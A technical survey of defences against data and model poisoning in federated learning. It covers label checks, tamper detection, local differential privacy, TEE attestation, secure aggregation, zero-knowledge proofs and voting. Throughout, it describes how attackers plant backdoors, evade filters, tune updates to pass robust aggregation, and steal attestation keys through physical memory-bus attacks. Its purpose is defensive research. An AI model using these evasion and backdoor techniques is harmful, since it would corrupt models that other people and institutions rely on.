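A label check could catch that example by comparing each label with a trusted model's prediction and holding back any example for which the model confidently predicts a different label. The check can fail if the trusted model has itself been poisoned. If the client uses the current global model, and an attacker has already trained it to classify Southwest planes as trucks, the check would reject correctly labelled photographs of those planes and accept the attacker's. A separate model, trained earlier on data that the operator has inspected, would avoid this problem but might misclassify a client's rare cases.

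### Detecting changes to stored data

Another check looks for changes to the data between collection and training. Jodayree's doctoral thesis, *Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Machine Learning* (2023), proposes that the device create a small key file whenever it saves a file of training data. The key file contains a password that the server issued for the current training, a checksum, and the values and positions of 75 randomly chosen bytes. The device encrypts the key file with the server's public key. Before training, the system compares the key file with the data file, and a mismatch indicates that somebody has altered the data.

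The checksum in this design records the size of the file, so a change that keeps the length the same has to show up in the 75 sampled bytes. If an attacker alters a fraction $f$ of the file, the chance of detection is roughly

$$1-(1-f)^{75}$$

Checking a small random sample of the file's bytes has a more than 99.9% chance of detecting tampering when the attacker alters a tenth of the file, but only a 53% chance when the attacker alters a hundredth. If the attacker changes one byte in a file of 100,000, which may be enough to flip a label, the chance is less than one in a thousand. An ordinary cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, would reveal any of these changes.

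The design could detect tampering by an intruder who can edit stored data but doesn't have the password. It offers little protection against someone who controls the device, because that person has the password and the public key and can make a new key file for the altered data. It also wouldn't detect data that were already bad when the device first saved them. A client that starts with mislabelled pictures can train on the same ones every round, although Jodayree argues that a successful poisoner has to keep changing the data from round to round.

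### Who can skip the check

Screening on the device is most useful when nobody is trying to evade it. For example, if a broken sensor keeps reporting a pulse of zero, a simple range check will remove that reading every time.

Checking data on the device also helps when an outsider corrupts the data reaching an honest device, because the device still runs the check and the attacker has to stay within its limits. In the attack on traffic detectors described earlier, an honest gateway could have screened out large bursts, but any threshold that let ordinary traffic through might also have let through the small amounts the attackers sent.

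Someone who controls the device can get around the check without deleting it, either by running it on clean data while training on something else or by replacing the model after it passes the local review. *VerifiableFL* (2024) starts from the problem of such undetected departures from the training protocol. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code is running, is meant to deal with this.

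Shipping the check to every device also lets an attacker test poisoned examples against the filter on their own phone until some get through. A central server can keep its thresholds secret and limit how often anyone can try.

### False alarms

Suppose that 1% of devices are bad and that a check flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the honest ones. Of 10,000 devices, 100 are bad, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest devices. The share of flagged devices that are really bad is

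$$\frac{90}{90+495} \approx 15\%$$

If 1% of devices are bad, a check with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate is wrong about more than five of every six devices it flags. If only 0.1% are bad, the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for data poisoning, fewer than 2% of flagged devices are bad. For even half the alarms to be correct in the 1% case, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.9%.

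Bobi's design applies several reviews in turn, and whether that helps depends on how the system combines their results. The next table is for two checks with the rates above, assuming their errors are independent.

| Rule for flagging a device | Bad devices flagged, of 100 | Honest devices flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flagged devices that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails a single check | 90 | 495 | 15% |
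| It fails at least one of two checks | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| It fails both checks | 81 | 25 | 77% |

In the patent's diagrams, a failure at any review leads to an incident response, which is the rule in the middle row. That rule catches nearly every bad device but almost doubles the number of false alarms. Requiring two failures would make an alarm much more reliable, but it would miss 19 bad devices instead of one. Real checks would probably gain less than the bottom row suggests, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a data filter and a model review may both flag the hospital with rare-disease patients.

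How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. A keyboard system with thousands of phones in each round can ignore a random 5% of updates without much loss. Investigating 495 honest users or excluding one hospital out of ten is more serious. False alarms also tend to affect the same unusual clients every time, so even a small false-alarm rate can leave the model with almost no data from some groups of people.

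### Poisoning when the device adds noise

Bobi's design adds noise on the phone, and it might seem that noise would also blur an attacker's contribution. In local differential privacy, each client adds the noise itself, so it doesn't have to trust the server. A noisy procedure $M$ satisfies the definition with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two data sets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one example, and any output $y$,

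$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that one example hardly changes what the server is likely to receive. The definition limits what an honest client reveals but not what a dishonest client sends.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, attacked three methods of this kind. In LDPSGD, the client computes an adjustment to the model for each training example, shrinks any that exceed a set length, and adds noise to their average. On an honest device, this also serves as a defence during local training, because no single mislabelled example can change the model very much. PrivateFL does the same but keeps one extra layer of the model on the device to allow for differences between clients. LDP-FL trains normally and then replaces each parameter with one of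 two fixed values, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the true value.

The attackers controlled 2 of 20 clients. In the simpler attack, their clients trained to increase the model's error. In the stronger attack, model replacement, the attackers estimated the honest clients' models by training normally on their own data. Wang and colleagues ran each attack both with the noise step in place and with the attackers skipping it.

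The table gives the percentage of test images that the final model got wrong, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for CIFAR-10 photographs with the larger of two networks. Random guessing among ten categories would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Method and data | No attack | Reverse training, noise applied | Reverse training, noise skipped | Replacement, noise applied | Replacement, noise skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
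| LDPSGD, digits | 5.2 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| LDPSGD, photographs | 36.8 | 60.6 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| PrivateFL, digits | 5.1 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 90.2 |
| PrivateFL, photographs | 37.0 | 59.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| LDP-FL, digits | 11.3 | 64.1 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| LDP-FL, photographs | 21.7 | 53.5 | 51.9 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

Skipping the noise made reverse training more damaging in 10 of the 12 combinations of method, data and network that the paper tested. The replacement attack raised the error to between 83% and 90% in all 12 even with the noise step in place, so proof that a client had added its noise would not have protected these models.

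Noise also makes malicious updates harder for the server to recognise. In the toy round, the honest values of each parameter had a standard deviation of about 0.08. If every client added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, that would grow to about 0.51. An attacker who shifts its values by one standard deviation could then move them six times as far without standing out. The honest clients' noise would partly cancel in the average, but a shift that several attackers made in the same direction would not. The server also can't easily test each client's model separately when LDP-FL has reduced every parameter to one of two values.

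Filtering at the server reduced the damage from the basic attacks. Wang and colleagues tried Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates instead of keeping one, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter. When they used LDPSGD on a set of clothing images and 15% of clients were malicious, the basic attacks raised the error from about 22% to at most 31% under Multi-Krum and at most 39% under the trimmed mean.

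Adaptive attacks were much more effective. Against Multi-Krum, the attackers kept their models as close to the centre of the honest models as the nearest honest one. With LDPSGD and PrivateFL, the error passed 60% when 15% of clients were malicious and approached 80% when 20% were. LDP-FL tolerated more malicious clients on the two simpler image sets, where it took 20 to 25% of clients to do serious harm. These attackers could read every honest client's upload before sending their own, but ordinary encrypted connections should prevent them from reading the uploads.

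The main experiments resemble a small group of institutions much more than a phone network. Two bad clients out of 20 is 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% considered above. The clients' data were also nearly uniform, which should have made the attackers easier to spot. Bobi's design adds noise to the data set before training, not to the training steps or the finished model, so none of these results directly measures that design.

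Two of the three methods, LDPSGD and PrivateFL, also gave weak privacy. They ran with $\varepsilon$ at 13 for digits and 85 for photographs. An $\varepsilon$ of 13 allows a single example to make an output up to about 440,000 times more likely. A stricter setting would need more noise. It would also make it harder to repeat a run that an attacker ruined, because each round uses up part of a client's privacy budget, the total that it may reveal, and the server can't readily ask clients to rejoin once they have used it up.

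## Hardware that attests what code ran

The owner of a device can normally skip or replace any check that runs on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware meant to prevent this. It runs a program in protected memory that the owner can't read or change, even with full control of the operating system. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. ARM's TrustZone is a version for phones and other small devices. In all of them, the owner still decides when the program starts and stops, and which data reach it.

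### How attestation works

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe how a phone can check a program in a data centre before sending it any data. This is remote attestation, and it works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code, with instructions that let anyone build exactly the same file from it. Anyone can then compute the file's hash.
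2. When the server starts, the processor measures the first software that loads, which means that it computes that software's hash. Each piece of software then measures the next one, up to the application.
3. The application creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE. The processor signs a statement that ties the measurements to the public key, and the manufacturer vouches for the processor's signature.
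4. The phone checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it accepts.
5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts its data with the public key. Only the measured program can decrypt them.

The statement has to include the public key. Otherwise a dishonest operator could forward a genuine statement from a TEE, attach its own key, and read whatever the phone sent.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes Meta's analytics system, in which the signed statement also covers the program's startup settings. This matters because a program that adds noise gives no privacy if the operator has set the noise to zero.

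Attestation establishes which program started. The program may still contain a mistake, and somebody may still feed it false data.

### Training inside a TEE on the client

Clients can also attest to the server. The client's processor signs a statement about the training program, and the server rejects any update that lacks one. According to Daly and colleagues, Intel's OpenFL has clients train inside SGX enclaves, and a TEE on the server checks which code they ran before using their updates. If the training program includes data screening and norm clipping, the client can't skip them.

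In the toy round, attestation would stop client 10 from sending (−19, 0.5), because no honest run of the program would produce that update. The program could also count the examples itself, so client 10 could no longer just report 900 examples while holding 100. The client could still reach a count of 900 by feeding in each example nine times.

The attacker would only be able to poison the training data. Judging by Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction results, doing the same damage that way would take 50 to 250 times as many malicious clients.

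Attested training can't show that the data were true. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) notes that secure code execution in general hinders model poisoning by clients but doesn't prevent data poisoning. If client 10 labels its photographs of Southwest planes as trucks, the TEE will train on them, and the processor will sign an accurate statement of what code ran. Moving the code that reads a sensor into the TEE would also stop the owner from editing stored readings, but in a pregnancy app like Bobi's, the owner could still put the blood pressure cuff on somebody else's arm.

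As with any check sent to the device, the owner can also test poisoned data sets outside the trusted execution environment, then give the attested program the one that did the most harm.

PPFL, which Mo, Haddadi and colleagues published in 2021, was an early system for training in a client's TEE to protect privacy. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that neither PPFL nor GradSec, a later system with less overhead, uses the TEE against poisoning.

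PPFL trains the model one layer at a time because a TEE has little memory. Ten million parameters take up 40 MB at four bytes each, and training needs at least another 40 MB for the gradients. When a program outgrows an SGX enclave's memory, the processor has to swap data in and out, and this swapping causes most of the slowdown.

Researchers disagree about how much overhead PPFL adds. Mo and colleagues measured up to about 15% more processor time, 18% more memory and 21% more energy use on the client. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022), which presents GradSec as an improvement, calls the overhead substantial.

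*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, TrustFL, which uses the TEE to check a client's training only periodically. That should reduce overhead, but model replacement can succeed in a single round. Checking one round in ten, chosen at random, would miss a one-round attack 90% of the time.

Google doesn't attest the phones in its system. Eichner and colleagues explain that TEEs aren't widely available on devices and that the client code has to fit into other companies' apps. The GradSec paper adds that Intel seems to plan SGX only for servers. Client attestation is therefore more practical for hospitals and rented servers than for phones.

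### Combining updates inside a TEE on the server

A TEE on the server can reduce the conflict between privacy and inspection. The program inside it can examine each update separately, while the operator sees only the combined result. It could find client 10's update of (−19, 0.5) and shrink it without showing anybody the other nine. Researchers have run Krum inside a TEE in this way, but Krum is an awkward choice because it outputs a single client's update, which the TEE is supposed to keep private.

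The attested program also makes it harder for a dishonest server to ignore the updates and invent a result. But a TEE loses its memory when it crashes, so a long training run has to save its progress in an encrypted file on the operator's disks. The operator can't read the file, but it can restore an old copy (a rollback) or start two copies of the program from the same saved point (a fork).

Suppose a TEE adds secret noise $z$ to each sum before releasing it. The operator runs a round with client 10 and nine fake clients that send zeros, and gets $(-0.2,\ 1.4) + z$. It then rewinds the TEE and runs the round again with ten fake clients. If the noise is the same both times, the second result is $z$, and subtracting it from the first leaves client 10's private update. Drawing fresh noise for each run doesn't prevent this, because the operator can repeat the first run many times and average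 the noise away.

### Google's system

Google's phones upload encrypted data that only programs listed in a public log may process. To enforce this, each phone in the design Eichner and colleagues describe checks the attestation of a single program, a key service that itself runs in TEEs. The service releases the decryption keys only to a TEE running a program allowed for that upload. The key service's own software must also appear in the log, which an independent non-profit organisation runs.

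To prevent rollback, the key service stores the record of each program's progress together with the decryption keys, so wiping the record also destroys access to the data. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and saves its progress after every round. If it crashes during round 206, it can resume from the end of any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't resume from an earlier round, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time with different noise.

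The design assumes that the operator, its engineers and other clients may all be dishonest. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the hardware manufacturer isn't colluding with the operator. The design guarantees that only the listed programs can process the uploads, and that anyone can check how those programs protect privacy. The guarantee doesn't cover processor flaws or side channels, which are indirect clues such as a program's timing or memory access pattern.

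Daly and colleagues report that an English keyboard model took three weeks to train on the new system, compared with two months on the one it replaced, and used a third as much privacy budget, with no loss on the main typing measures. The comparison doesn't show how much the TEEs slow training, because the new system also moved training off the phones. Much larger models may need TEEs that include graphics processors.

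The guarantee does less to protect the model's integrity. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the key service doesn't keep out data from fake clients. Differential privacy limits what the operator can learn by using fake clients, but the made-up text those clients submit could still poison the model.

The operator can also supply unencrypted settings while the program runs, and the public log shows how the program uses them but not what they are. If the starting model was supplied this way, a reader of the log couldn't tell whether it already contained a backdoor. The finished model leaves the TEE unencrypted, so the operator could alter it before shipping it unless the TEE signs it and phones check the signature.

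### Clients that audit the enclave

In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025), clients watch for rollbacks and forks. The threat model is an attacker who controls the server and a fixed share of the clients but can't break into the TEE.

Each round uses a separate copy of the enclave, which reads a history of the earlier rounds. Every entry in the history contains a hash of the previous one, so the server can't edit an old entry without being detected. The server must present the enclave's attestation and a hash of the history to a group of auditors, which are clients that the previous round's enclave drew at random from a list of candidates. An auditor signs only if the attestation is valid and the auditor hasn't already signed for the same history. The enclave releases nothing until enough auditors have signed.

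Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors per round are enough when 10% of clients are corrupt and another 10% drop out. Suppose the enclave needs 86 of the 129 signatures. Two rival copies would need 172 between them, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign for both. Honest auditors refuse to do that, and on average only 13 of the 129 are corrupt. The chance of drawing 43 or more corrupt auditors is below one in a trillion in any round, so over 10,000 rounds it stays below the paper's limit of one in 100 million.

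Auditing places little burden on clients. An auditor receives about 5 KB and sends back 64 bytes. With ten million clients and 10,000 rounds, clients would audit an average of 0.13 times each, so most would never audit.

The number of auditors rises quickly if few clients are online, because the server proposes the candidates and corrupt clients could make up much of a short list. The design also needs a trusted registry to certify that the share of corrupt clients is below the limit. An operator that could freely register fake clients would defeat the design.

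This protects the clients' privacy but not the model. The auditors never see the updates, so they can't catch a poisoned one. The server also supplies the model that clients train from in each round, and the privacy proof holds for any model it sends, including a tampered one.

### Several servers in place of one

An operator can damage a model by dropping some updates, without tampering with the TEE or altering any update. If the server drops client 10's message in the round with the rare-disease hospital, the mean is (1.0, 0.5) instead of (0.88, 0.59), and the model learns nothing about the disease. Wu and colleagues judge that Google's 2024 design prevents the replay of a round but not this kind of censorship.

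DIST-FL replaces the single server with $2f+1$ servers, each with its own TEE, and assumes that at most $f$ of them are malicious. The malicious servers may work together, drop messages and restore old states, but they can't see inside a TEE. In each round, one server acts as leader and sends the others a list of the clients whose updates it has received. The others send the leader any updates it is missing. The leader's TEE can't combine the updates until $f+1$ servers, and therefore at least one honest server, have confirmed the list. The servers then record the result in a shared append-only ledger, so the leader can't run the round again and release a different result.

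Wu and colleagues tested two forms of censorship. In one, the attacker let through only 20 of the usual 50 updates. In the other, the attacker knew which clients had a certain kind of image, such as trucks, and excluded those clients. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent on two sets of images. For the second attack, the accuracy covers only images of the excluded kind.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, one TEE | CIFAR-10, DIST-FL | FEMNIST, one TEE | FEMNIST, DIST-FL |
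|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer clients | 72 | 86.6 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Chosen clients excluded | 12.5 | 84.0 | 15.2 | 81.6 |

Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that DIST-FL matches the performance of a single trusted execution environment (TEE). That holds for accuracy, but DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, compared with 1,210 seconds for one TEE. A cryptographic alternative had reached only 39% after 2,097 seconds.

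The protection also depends on who owns the servers. If one company runs them all and is dishonest, there is little reason to assume that most of the servers will be honest. A consortium of hospitals could avoid relying on a single owner by having each hospital run one server.

Wu and colleagues rely on standard robust aggregation inside the TEE to handle malicious clients, which they say it can readily neutralise. The attacks of Baruch and colleagues are evidence to the contrary, because they did more damage against robust rules than against plain averaging, and running a rule such as Krum inside a TEE does not change the test it applies.

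### Physical attacks

All these designs depend on attackers being unable to extract the processor's secrets. Eichner and colleagues treat attacks that need physical access to the hardware as out of scope because they take great sophistication and have no known remedy. In late 2025, academic teams published three attacks that weaken the argument about sophistication. Each requires someone to open the server and attach a device to the connection between the processor and its memory.

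*Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, used a device costing about $50 on servers with DDR4 memory. It could read and change memory that SGX was supposed to protect, and on AMD's SEV-SNP it let a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation. *WireTap*, by Seto, Duran and colleagues, also worked on DDR4 and recovered the key that an SGX server uses to sign its attestations. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory and cost less than $1,000. It extracted secret keys from systems protected by TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys in some cases.

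Anyone with a stolen attestation key can sign a false statement that an approved program ran in a TEE. Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs do not cover physical attacks of this kind.

In a guarded data centre, an outsider would have to get past locks, cameras and staff to attach such a device. An attacker who owns the machine faces none of these obstacles and can take as long as necessary. This seriously weakens attestation by clients, because the machine's owner is the party under suspicion. With a stolen key, client 10 could present (−19, 0.5) as the output of the approved program. It could also sign for any number of fake clients, unless the server accepted only one client per processor.

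Hospitals and people who rent out machines may well use the types of server that these attacks broke. The attacks don't apply directly to phones, which have different TEEs and usually have soldered memory.

A data centre's guards don't protect clients from its operator. Eichner and colleagues accept that the first version of their system isn't fully robust against a malicious operator who can exploit a flaw in the processor. They propose combining TEEs with secure multi-party computation, which splits the work so that no single party can read the data even if one TEE fails.

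## Checking updates that the server may not read

An update can reveal the examples a client trained on, so clients need to hide their updates from the server. Cryptography can do this without relying on secure hardware, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the updates.

### Recovering other clients' text

In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered other clients' sentences word for word without seeing any single update. Their attacker is a client that follows the protocol and keeps each model the server sends it. It subtracts each model from the next to get the mean update, then removes its own contribution. In the toy round with the rare-disease hospital, client 10 knows the mean, (0.88, 0.59), and its own update, (−0.2, 1.4), so it can work out that the other nine updates average (1.0, 0.5).

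The attacker must then separate the sentences mixed in that average. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In some models, training changes a token's input row only if the token occurs in the text, so the attacker can see which tokens the others used. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens and computes the update each would have caused. If the average contains that update at a consistent strength, the attacker accepts the sentence and subtracts its effect. It then repeats the search, because sentences with weaker effects are now easier to find.

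In one test, four clients each trained a model of 160 million parameters on 32 short sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and repeated subtraction brought the total to 100. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences across tests in which the average covered up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the number of values it uses to represent each token). Earlier attacks recovered no complete sentence under those conditions.

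The full attack works only on parallel-residual language models and assumes that clients fine-tune all the parameters. Recovery fell to about 42% when the average covered 512 sentences and approached zero when it covered far more. A group of four hospitals is therefore far more exposed than a Gboard round with 6,500 phones. The paper's claim of 100% precision also fails for longer texts. On emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong.

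Hiding individual updates from the server doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker uses only the models that every client receives. Clipping didn't help either, but random noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a UK government post written with the US standards institute NIST, describes a method in which each client adds a little noise before the server combines the updates. If the server sees only the sum, each of 100 clients can add a tenth of the noise the sum needs, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients. If ten clients add no noise, the sum still has about 95% of the intended amount. The noise reduces accuracy, especially in large neural networks, although fine-tuning a model already trained on public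 data makes this reduction smaller.

A server that reads each update separately has an easier task than the attacking client because one client's update mixes fewer sentences. *TIGER* (2026) studies attacks by servers that follow the protocol. It notes that a server can extract much more by altering the model it sends out, though clients may detect this if they can audit the model.

### Hiding updates with pairwise masks

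Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, describe the usual method. Each pair of clients $u$ and $v$ agrees on a secret list of random numbers, $z_{u,v}$, called a mask. The client with the lower number adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it:

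$$y_u = \Delta_u + \sum_{v>u} z_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} z_{u,v}$$

Suppose only clients 1, 2 and 10 take part. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask (7.3, −4.1), clients 1 and 10 share (−2.6, 8.8), and clients 2 and 10 share (5.0, 3.2).

| Client | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | + (7.3, −4.1) + (−2.6, 8.8) | (5.7, 5.2) |
| 2 | (1.1, 0.5) | − (7.3, −4.1) + (5.0, 3.2) | (−1.2, 7.8) |
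| 10 | (−0.2, 1.4) | − (−2.6, 8.8) − (5.0, 3.2) | (−2.6, −10.6) |
| Sum | (1.9, 2.4) | (0, 0) | (1.9, 2.4) |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. A masked value is then equally likely to be any number in the range, so it reveals nothing by itself.

If client 10 disconnects before sending anything, its masks don't cancel, and the server gets (4.5, 13.0) instead of (2.1, 1.0). The clients prepare for this by giving each other shares of their secrets. If enough clients remain, the server can use their shares to remove the leftover masks.

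If client 10 is an attacker and sends (−19, 0.5), its masked message looks as random as the other clients' messages. The sum becomes (−16.9, 1.5), which is clearly wrong, but the server can't tell which client caused it.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A size limit stops one client from overpowering the average, but the server can't measure an update that it can't read. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, have each client supply a zero-knowledge proof that its update is within the limit. The proof works as follows:

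1. The client makes a commitment to each number in its update. A commitment hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later.
2. The client proves that every committed number lies within a permitted range.
3. To limit the length of the whole update to $B$, it also commits to the square of each number and proves that $\sum_j \Delta_j^2 < B^2$.
4. The server checks the proofs and discards any update that fails. It then adds the remaining commitments, which gives it the sum but none of the individual numbers.

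The range check is necessary even when the limit is on the update's total length, because the arithmetic wraps around and a client could otherwise choose a huge number whose square wraps to a small one. The server also has to check that the masks cancel, since a client that used the wrong masks could change the sum to any value. The original secure aggregation protocol protects privacy but doesn't guarantee a correct result.

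To set the limit, the server can ask clients for the lengths of their updates and take 1.5 times the median. False reports do little harm unless about half the clients send them. In the toy round, the limit would be about 1.71, so the server would reject (−19, 0.5) from client 10 but accept the rare-disease hospital's update, which has length 1.41. An attacker could still send (−1.7, 0) with a valid proof and bring the mean to (0.73, 0.45).

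For an update with 262,000 parameters, the proof took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slower one. Each client had to upload 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each client's proof. The times and upload size grow in proportion to the model. For a Gboard model with ten million parameters, every phone would have to upload nearly 3 GB in every round.

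Lycklama and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation because it limits each parameter separately and checks only a random sample. The server picks the sample after the clients have committed to their updates, and the proof takes nine seconds. If at least 0.5% of an attacker's parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 misses them all less than once in 100 million attempts. But if the attacker changes only ten of the 262,000 parameters, a sample of that size catches the attack about 13% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues argue that such a narrow attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) rejects sampling in a similar system because a large change to one or a few parameters can corrupt a model.

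The largest model in the RoFL tests had 818,000 parameters and learned to generate Shakespearean text. With sampling, the proofs lengthened each round from 881 to 1,114 seconds and multiplied the traffic by 25.

*EIFFeL* (2021) describes a more general system, in which the operator can choose any check and the protocol removes updates that fail it. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the system trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as training without an attack, at 2.4 seconds per round. The clients check the updates jointly, so traffic grows with the square of the number of clients.

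ACORN reduces the traffic by letting a client commit to its whole update in 256 bits rather than to each number separately. In under 80 seconds, a laptop can prove that each of 250,000 parameters is within a limit. The next table, from Bell and colleagues' ACORN paper, compares how much data each client has to send when up to 5% of clients drop out or misbehave. They extrapolated the smaller figure for RoFL and the larger one for EIFFeL.

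| Method | 100 clients, 10,000 parameters | 1,000 clients, 262,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without a check | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
| RoFL | over 2 MB | over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB |
| ACORN, detection only | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN, with removal | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |

The detection-only version adds almost no traffic, but a single invalid update makes the whole round fail. Even if only 0.1% of phones are malicious, almost every round of 6,500 phones will include at least one, so attackers could halt training by sending bad proofs. The version that removes invalid updates avoids this, but it needs more exchanges between clients and server, and its security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol. Its traffic also rises to 14 MB per client if it must tolerate a third of clients dropping out or misbehaving.

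None of these savings changes which attacks can pass a size check. Lycklama and colleagues tested one malicious client that took part in every round and always stayed within the size limit. Its attempt to make the model classify green cars as birds never reached a 10% success rate. Against Southwest planes, which are rare in the data, the success rate reached 50% after 500 rounds. Poisoned data alone was also fairly effective against rare targets, because the attacker didn't need an unusually large update. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made them behave more like rare ones and helped the attack succeed.

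Such an attacker would rarely get enough turns among millions of phones, but it would in a small group of hospitals.

Checks require fewer resources if each client splits its update between two servers that don't share what they receive. For instance, client 10 could split −0.2 into 5.1 and −5.3. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on conversations with companies, that organisations have struggled to set up such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit. Su, Bangalore and colleagues write in *SCIF* that when a server is malicious, existing protocols of this kind mainly protect privacy and don't ensure that the inputs are valid.

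### Comparing groups of clients

Another approach is to reveal the totals of small groups, which the server can compare as if each group were one client. Each round, *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) shuffles the clients into clusters of four or five, and the server applies an ordinary robust rule, such as Krum, to the cluster totals.

In this design, the members of a cluster add their updates using entangled quantum particles. Each client rotates its particle by an angle that represents one parameter, and the server measures only the combined angle. Small clusters are necessary because entanglement among many particles is too fragile. The evidence comes from mathematical analysis and simulations, in which sums were more accurate in small clusters than in one large group. Comparing the totals doesn't require quantum hardware and would also work with pairwise masks.

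No client proves anything about its update. An attacker passes if its cluster's total looks normal, and being averaged with four honest clients helps to hide it. When the server does reject a cluster, it also loses the honest clients in it. If a share $p$ of clients is malicious and each cluster has $k$ members, the chance that a cluster contains no attacker is

$$(1-p)^k$$

With clusters of five, 59% of clusters have no malicious clients when 10% of all clients are malicious, but only 33% do when 20% are. Robust aggregation rules generally need most of their inputs to be honest, so this design stops being reliable when about 13% of clients are malicious.

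Small clusters also weaken privacy. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 78% of the sentences from a total over four clients, about the size of one cluster. Reshuffling weakens privacy further because the server can estimate client 10's typical update by comparing a cluster's totals from rounds with and without that client. This would help the server find a persistent attacker, but it would also reveal something about honest clients.

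The quantum version has a further weakness. Each client reports the largest number in its update, and the server uses the highest reported value to scale every client's angles. A client that reported an enormous number would shrink all the angles, possibly until they could not be distinguished from measurement noise.

Nakada, Anada and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, don't merge the groups at all. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote on every prediction. Because each client belongs to one group, a malicious client can change at most one vote. Suppose that seven of nine models correctly identify a tumour and two don't. One malicious client can reduce the result to 6–3 and two can reduce it to 5–4, so the prediction survives any two malicious clients, whatever they send. Leaving ties aside, the certified accuracy for $m$ malicious clients is the share of test inputs for which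 the correct answer leads by at least $2m$ votes:

$$\text{CA}(m) = \Pr[\text{lead} \ge 2m]$$

This guarantee covers backdoors as well as untargeted attacks, but it requires at least $2m$ models. If 0.1% of a million phones were malicious, the operator would need at least 2,000 models and would have to run them all for each prediction. Voting is more practical for a small consortium, though it may not help with rare cases. If only client 10 has data on a disease, only its group's model can learn to recognise it, and the others will outvote that model.

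Earlier voting systems assigned clients to groups at random, which can leave a group with no examples of some categories. CARVY-FL uses each client's first update to estimate what kind of data it has, then spreads clients with similar data across the groups. In image tests where different types of client had no categories in common, it tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping.

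To group clients this way, the server has to read each client's first update separately, which secure aggregation is supposed to prevent. An attacker could also send a misleading first update to influence where other clients are placed. The certificate counts only the votes that an attacker can change within its own group. Nakada and colleagues address manipulation of the grouping only partly, through experiments.

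### Proving the whole training run

A client could instead prove that it computed its update by the agreed procedure. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system for such proofs. The client commits to a data set and a model, then proves, without revealing either, that training on that data correctly produced that model. The number of training steps doesn't have to be fixed in advance, and the design aims to keep the proof small and quick to check.

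Kaizen lets a trainer prove to an outside verifier that a training run was carried out correctly. In federated learning, each client would also have to prove that the masked numbers it sends come from the model in the proof. Otherwise, a client could prove an honest run and then send an unrelated update, such as (−19, 0.5).

Most of the added computation goes into producing the proof. Software written for graphics processors can prove one training step in under a second for a network of ten million parameters and a batch of 64 small photographs. At that rate, proving the 50 or so local steps in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier would take up to 50 seconds per round, not counting any time needed to link the steps together. That is feasible for a hospital with suitable hardware but probably not for a phone. When the data aren't private, another machine can rerun some of the work instead,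 so no proof is needed.

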